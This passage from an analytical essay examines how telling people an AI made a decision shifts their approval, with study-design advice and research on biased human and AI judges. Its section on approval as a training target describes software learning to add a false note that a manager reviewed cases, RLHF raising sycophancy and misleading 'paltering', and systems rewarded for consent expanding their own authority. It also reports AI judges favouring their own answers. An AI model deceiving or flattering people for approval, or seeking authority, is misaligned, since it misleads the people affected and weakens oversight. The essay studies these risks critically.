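The *content effect* is the difference between the row averages, 65 − 59.5 = +5.5 points, so employees like the AI's splits better. The *label effect* is the difference between the column averages, 57.5 − 67 = −9.5 points. This is the disclosure effect when the comparison label is "a human", averaged over both authors' splits.

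If the company tells the truth, employees compare an AI's split that they know to be an AI's (60) with a manager's split that they know to be a manager's (64). The AI loses by 4 points, which is exactly the sum of the two effects: 5.5 − 9.5 = −4. This is no accident of the figures. Call the top row *a* and *b* and the second row *c* and *d*. Then

content effect = (*a* + *b* − *c* − *d*) ÷ 2

label effect = (*b* + *d* − *a* − *c*) ÷ 2

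content effect + label effect = *b* − *c*.

A blind study would give the opposite result. As before, let *p* be the probability that employees assign to an AI author when told nothing, and suppose it is the same for both splits. Approval is then 70 − 10*p* for the AI's split and 64 − 9*p* for the manager's, so the AI leads by 6 − *p* points. Since *p* lies between 0 and 1, the lead is always 5 to 6 points. A research team running a blind study could therefore report that employees prefer the AI's splits, while a team that disclosed who made each split could report that they prefer the manager's, and both would be right about the question they asked.

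Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found a similar reversal. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a small incident on a bus in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people chose which of two passages better matched a given style. They picked GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The midpoint of the last two figures is 54.7%, close to the result without labels, so the text gave GPT-4 an advantage of about 5 points over an even split, and the labels moved the result by about 7 points either way. Because 47.8% is too close to half to distinguish from chance, the result with true labels is better described as a tie than as a win for Queneau.

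The effects of the text and the label can also cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier study in which AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. When the labels were accurate, the two kinds of reply scored the same. Someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that neither the text nor the author mattered.

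Averages can mislead if the label affects some content more than others. In the invented table the effects are similar, since the AI label lowers approval by 10 points for the AI's splits and 9 for the manager's. But in Nahar, Tripto and colleagues' *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 people rated the logic of online comments, half of which contained a fallacy. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. Fallacious ones averaged 3.35 out of 5 when people believed a human had written them and 2.53 when they believed an AI had. If bonus decisions worked the same way, employees would rate good splits similarly under either label, but rate bad ones higher when they believed a manager had made them.

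### Filling the table without lying

Two of the four groups are falsely told that a manager made the AI's split or that an AI made the manager's. Medical researchers face the same problem with the *balanced placebo design*, in which half the participants get a drug and half a placebo, and researchers lie to half of each group about which they got. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, contrast this with an ordinary drug trial, where participants aren't told which they got but know that it could be either.

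The American Psychological Association's rules allow deception if the study is valuable enough, no honest method would work, the study isn't expected to cause severe distress and the researchers explain the deception afterwards. Miller and colleagues object that explaining it afterwards doesn't restore the choice people lost. They propose *authorised deception*, where participants agree in advance to be misled about something. In a study of labels, though, that warning might make people doubt the label. Economists are stricter. *What is considered deception in experimental economics?* (Charness, Samek and van de Ven, 2021) describes a consensus against giving false information but calls leaving information out a grey area.

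Lying about the source is even harder to defend when the bonuses are real, because Ben might take his complaint to a manager who had nothing to do with the decision. Researchers can instead withhold the source from two groups and tell the other two the truth. In the invented example, the truthful comparison gives −4 and the blind one gives 6 − *p*. Subtracting the blind figure from the truthful one gives −10 + *p*, which lies between −10 and −9. That is within half a point of the true label effect, and researchers get it without telling anyone anything false. This design also measures the effect of a disclosure rule.

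The calculation fails if people guess differently about who made the two splits, for instance because the AI's splits look suspiciously exact. Leaving out the label isn't neutral either. Zhu and Molnar's participants read an unlabelled email as if a person had written it, but Nahar and colleagues' participants were about as critical of unlabelled comments (2.40 for fallacious ones) as of comments labelled as AI. Researchers should therefore have people in the blind groups rate the decision and then ask them who they think made it.

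Another honest method is to use decisions that an AI and a manager both made. Each could divide the same 200 bonus pools without seeing the other's work. When they choose the same split, researchers can truthfully attribute it to either, although naming only one is arguably in Charness and colleagues' grey area. The drawback is that the two will mostly agree on easy cases. The method leaves out the cases where they disagree, which are the ones where an AI is most likely to provoke objections.

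### Labels also sway the raters

Labels can also affect the comparisons that developers use in preference training. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) had people compare human and AI versions of rephrased, summarised and persuasive texts. People slightly preferred the AI versions when the texts were unlabelled, but when labels were shown they preferred whichever text was labelled "Human Generated", even if the label was wrong. If a developer mixed human and AI answers and showed raters the sources, the reward model would partly learn the raters' preference for the "human" label.

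*Know Your Author* (2026), however, found no reliable effect of labels on ratings of short stories, which averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with none. The gap between the human and AI labels was still about 0.14 standard deviations, not far from the average of 0.21 that Zehnle and colleagues found across hundreds of experiments. The study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

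Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models as judges. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, AI judges were more sensitive to labels than people were. Thirteen models chose GPT-4's passages 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The gap between true and swapped labels was 34 points, compared with 14 for people. The models' gap stayed about as large when the label read "written by an award-winning AI".

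Nahar and colleagues' three AI judges, by contrast, rated the comments much the same under every label. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found small effects in three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models rated the writing quality of 90 AI-written texts from 0 to 10, and their ratings were 0.11 to 0.13 points lower on average when the filename credited an AI than when it contained a person's name. The rating format may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Haverals and Martin's judges had to choose between two labelled passages, so a label could decide the choice when the passages seemed about equally good, while the judges in the other two studies scored one text at a time.

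Scores for single documents shifted much more than Popov's averages did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an economics answer by Popov 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival model, but scored a passage from his unfinished book 0.56 points lower. A developer can't correct for this by adding a fixed number of points to every AI-labelled text, so it is simpler to remove the names before judging.

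Even hiding the label may not be enough. In Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues' *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. Revealing the names reduced this gap by 0.09 places.

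*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. In a blind test, its ten AI judges showed no general preference for their own work after adjustment for the work's quality and each judge's strictness. But each model had produced its work by picking 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, so the selections didn't reflect any model's writing style. Medical answers carry both a style and an opinion. A model that favours one treatment will recommend it and then rank highly any answer that does the same, even if it doesn't recognise its own work. Ansari and colleagues advise using judges from several developers.

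Chae and colleagues also ran a two-by-two test, crossing the true source of a selection with the label "your own selection" or "another language model". Judges gave an average of about 4.9 out of 7 under the first label and 4.5 under the second, whichever source was true. The true source made no difference partly because the researchers had paired selections of equal quality, so the main finding is the 0.4-point effect of the label.

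An AI judge's score can't replace informed approval from people. If the judge sees the label, the label may affect its score more or less than it would affect employees' approval. If the judge doesn't see the label, its score can measure only the content.

### When approval becomes the target

If developers train the bonus software on blind approval, it will get better at producing splits that people like, but the ratings won't reflect whether people accept software in that role. The software could reach 95% blind approval, and employees could still reject it when the company announces that software is dividing the bonuses.

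Training on informed approval includes the label's effect in the ratings, so it also rewards anything that reduces the approval lost to the label. Suppose that 60% of employees approve of an AI's split when it comes with no explanation, 64% when it comes with the true reasons and a month to object, and 67% when it comes with a warm note claiming that a manager weighed every case. If no manager did, the note is false, but it gets the highest score, and training would favour it even if the software had no intent to deceive.

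Training a chatbot on human feedback can raise its approval ratings while making it more misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after such training. Afterwards, evaluators gave more than 80% of its responses a perfect rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the training also increased all four kinds of misleading language the study measured, including unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that human evaluators tended to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. It also cites OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) links such preference data to an increase in uncritical agreement after training, and recommends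 auditing both the reward models and the way developers collect feedback.

Considered approval is a safer target because people have time to notice that a note is false. But it is slow to collect, and it loses its advantage if the system being trained writes the reasons that people reflect on. Consent is the worst target, because a system rewarded for obtaining it would learn to expand its own authority. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that satisfying expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects people or gains their compliance by shaping what they want.

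Developers can still train on approval of the content, as long as they penalise false statements separately and let somebody else explain the system to the people who judge it. They should measure consent outside the training process and never feed the answers back into it.

### Is approval the wrong standard?

Some philosophers think better measurements of approval still wouldn't show whether an AI acted rightly, because everyone can approve of a wrong decision. If an AI takes €100 from one employee and shares it among nine colleagues, 90% of the team may approve, whether or not they are told that an AI made the decision.

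Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, considers six candidates for what an AI should be aligned with: people's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if informed and rational, their interests, and values. He gives several reasons to doubt that revealed preferences should guide an AI. People want things that harm them, and some want to harm others. They also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. An employee who has received arbitrary bonuses for ten years may be content with a system only slightly less arbitrary.

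Better information doesn't solve this problem, since a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. Interests aren't a sufficient guide either, because stealing may be in a person's interest. Gabriel therefore favours values, meaning that the AI does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. But people disagree about morality, and building one group's doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone else. So he looks for principles that people with different beliefs could each endorse for their own reasons, and considers human rights a promising candidate.

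Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from their reasons and values. They want AI systems to meet standards that suit their role and that everyone with a stake has negotiated. Bonus software, for example, might have to treat equal work equally and be able to account for every euro. They add that preference training already works somewhat like this, because raters usually say whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

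Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also show how adding up answers can go wrong. If most users say they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories, their answers measure their enjoyment but not the effect on the writers' rights. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a majority vote will count it as harmless. The researchers suggest giving more weight, or in some cases a veto, to the people a harm would affect most.

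*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends the criticism to institutions. An AI that carries out its operator's intentions perfectly can still do damage if those intentions conflict with other people's. Ben's employer could use software that is perfectly aligned in this sense to pay everyone as little as they will tolerate.

These are good arguments against defining alignment as approval, but approval can still serve as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves call the preferences researchers collect "information" about what people care about. In a similar debate in economics, Hausman and McPherson argue, according to Sarch (2015), that preferences are good but fallible evidence of how well people's lives are going, even if a good life isn't the same as getting what one wants. Sarch replies that someone still has to show that this evidence is reliable enough.

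The reliability of approval depends on who approves and what they know. Employees who have seen how the software treated their work can judge well whether it overlooked something. Nine colleagues who shared a tenth colleague's €100 are poor judges of whether the split was fair to the tenth. A high approval rate should therefore count for less when the approvers profit, and a complaint from the person who lost should count for more than one vote in ten.

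Consent is different because it matters in itself, not only as evidence of something else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want stakeholders to agree on the standards, and Gabriel wants principles that people can endorse. Both proposals require asking people what they accept rather than inferring it from how much they like the results.

### What a study should report

A reader can tell what an approval figure means if the study reports:

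- the exact words participants read about the author, and who they thought the author was if they read nothing;
- the comparison used ("a human", no information, or "it could be either"), and any false statements, with how the researchers later corrected them;
- the content effect and the label effect separately, with their uncertainty, and whether the label mattered more for some decisions than for others;
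- whether the judges were decision subjects or onlookers, how the decision turned out for them, and how many people declined to take part because of the AI;
- whether the question was about the decision or about the AI's right to make it;
- who wrote any reasons that participants saw, and whether the reasons were true;
- for AI judges, which models they were, what names or filenames they could see, and how well their scores matched those of people who knew the author;
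- whether developers had trained the system on the same measure of approval.
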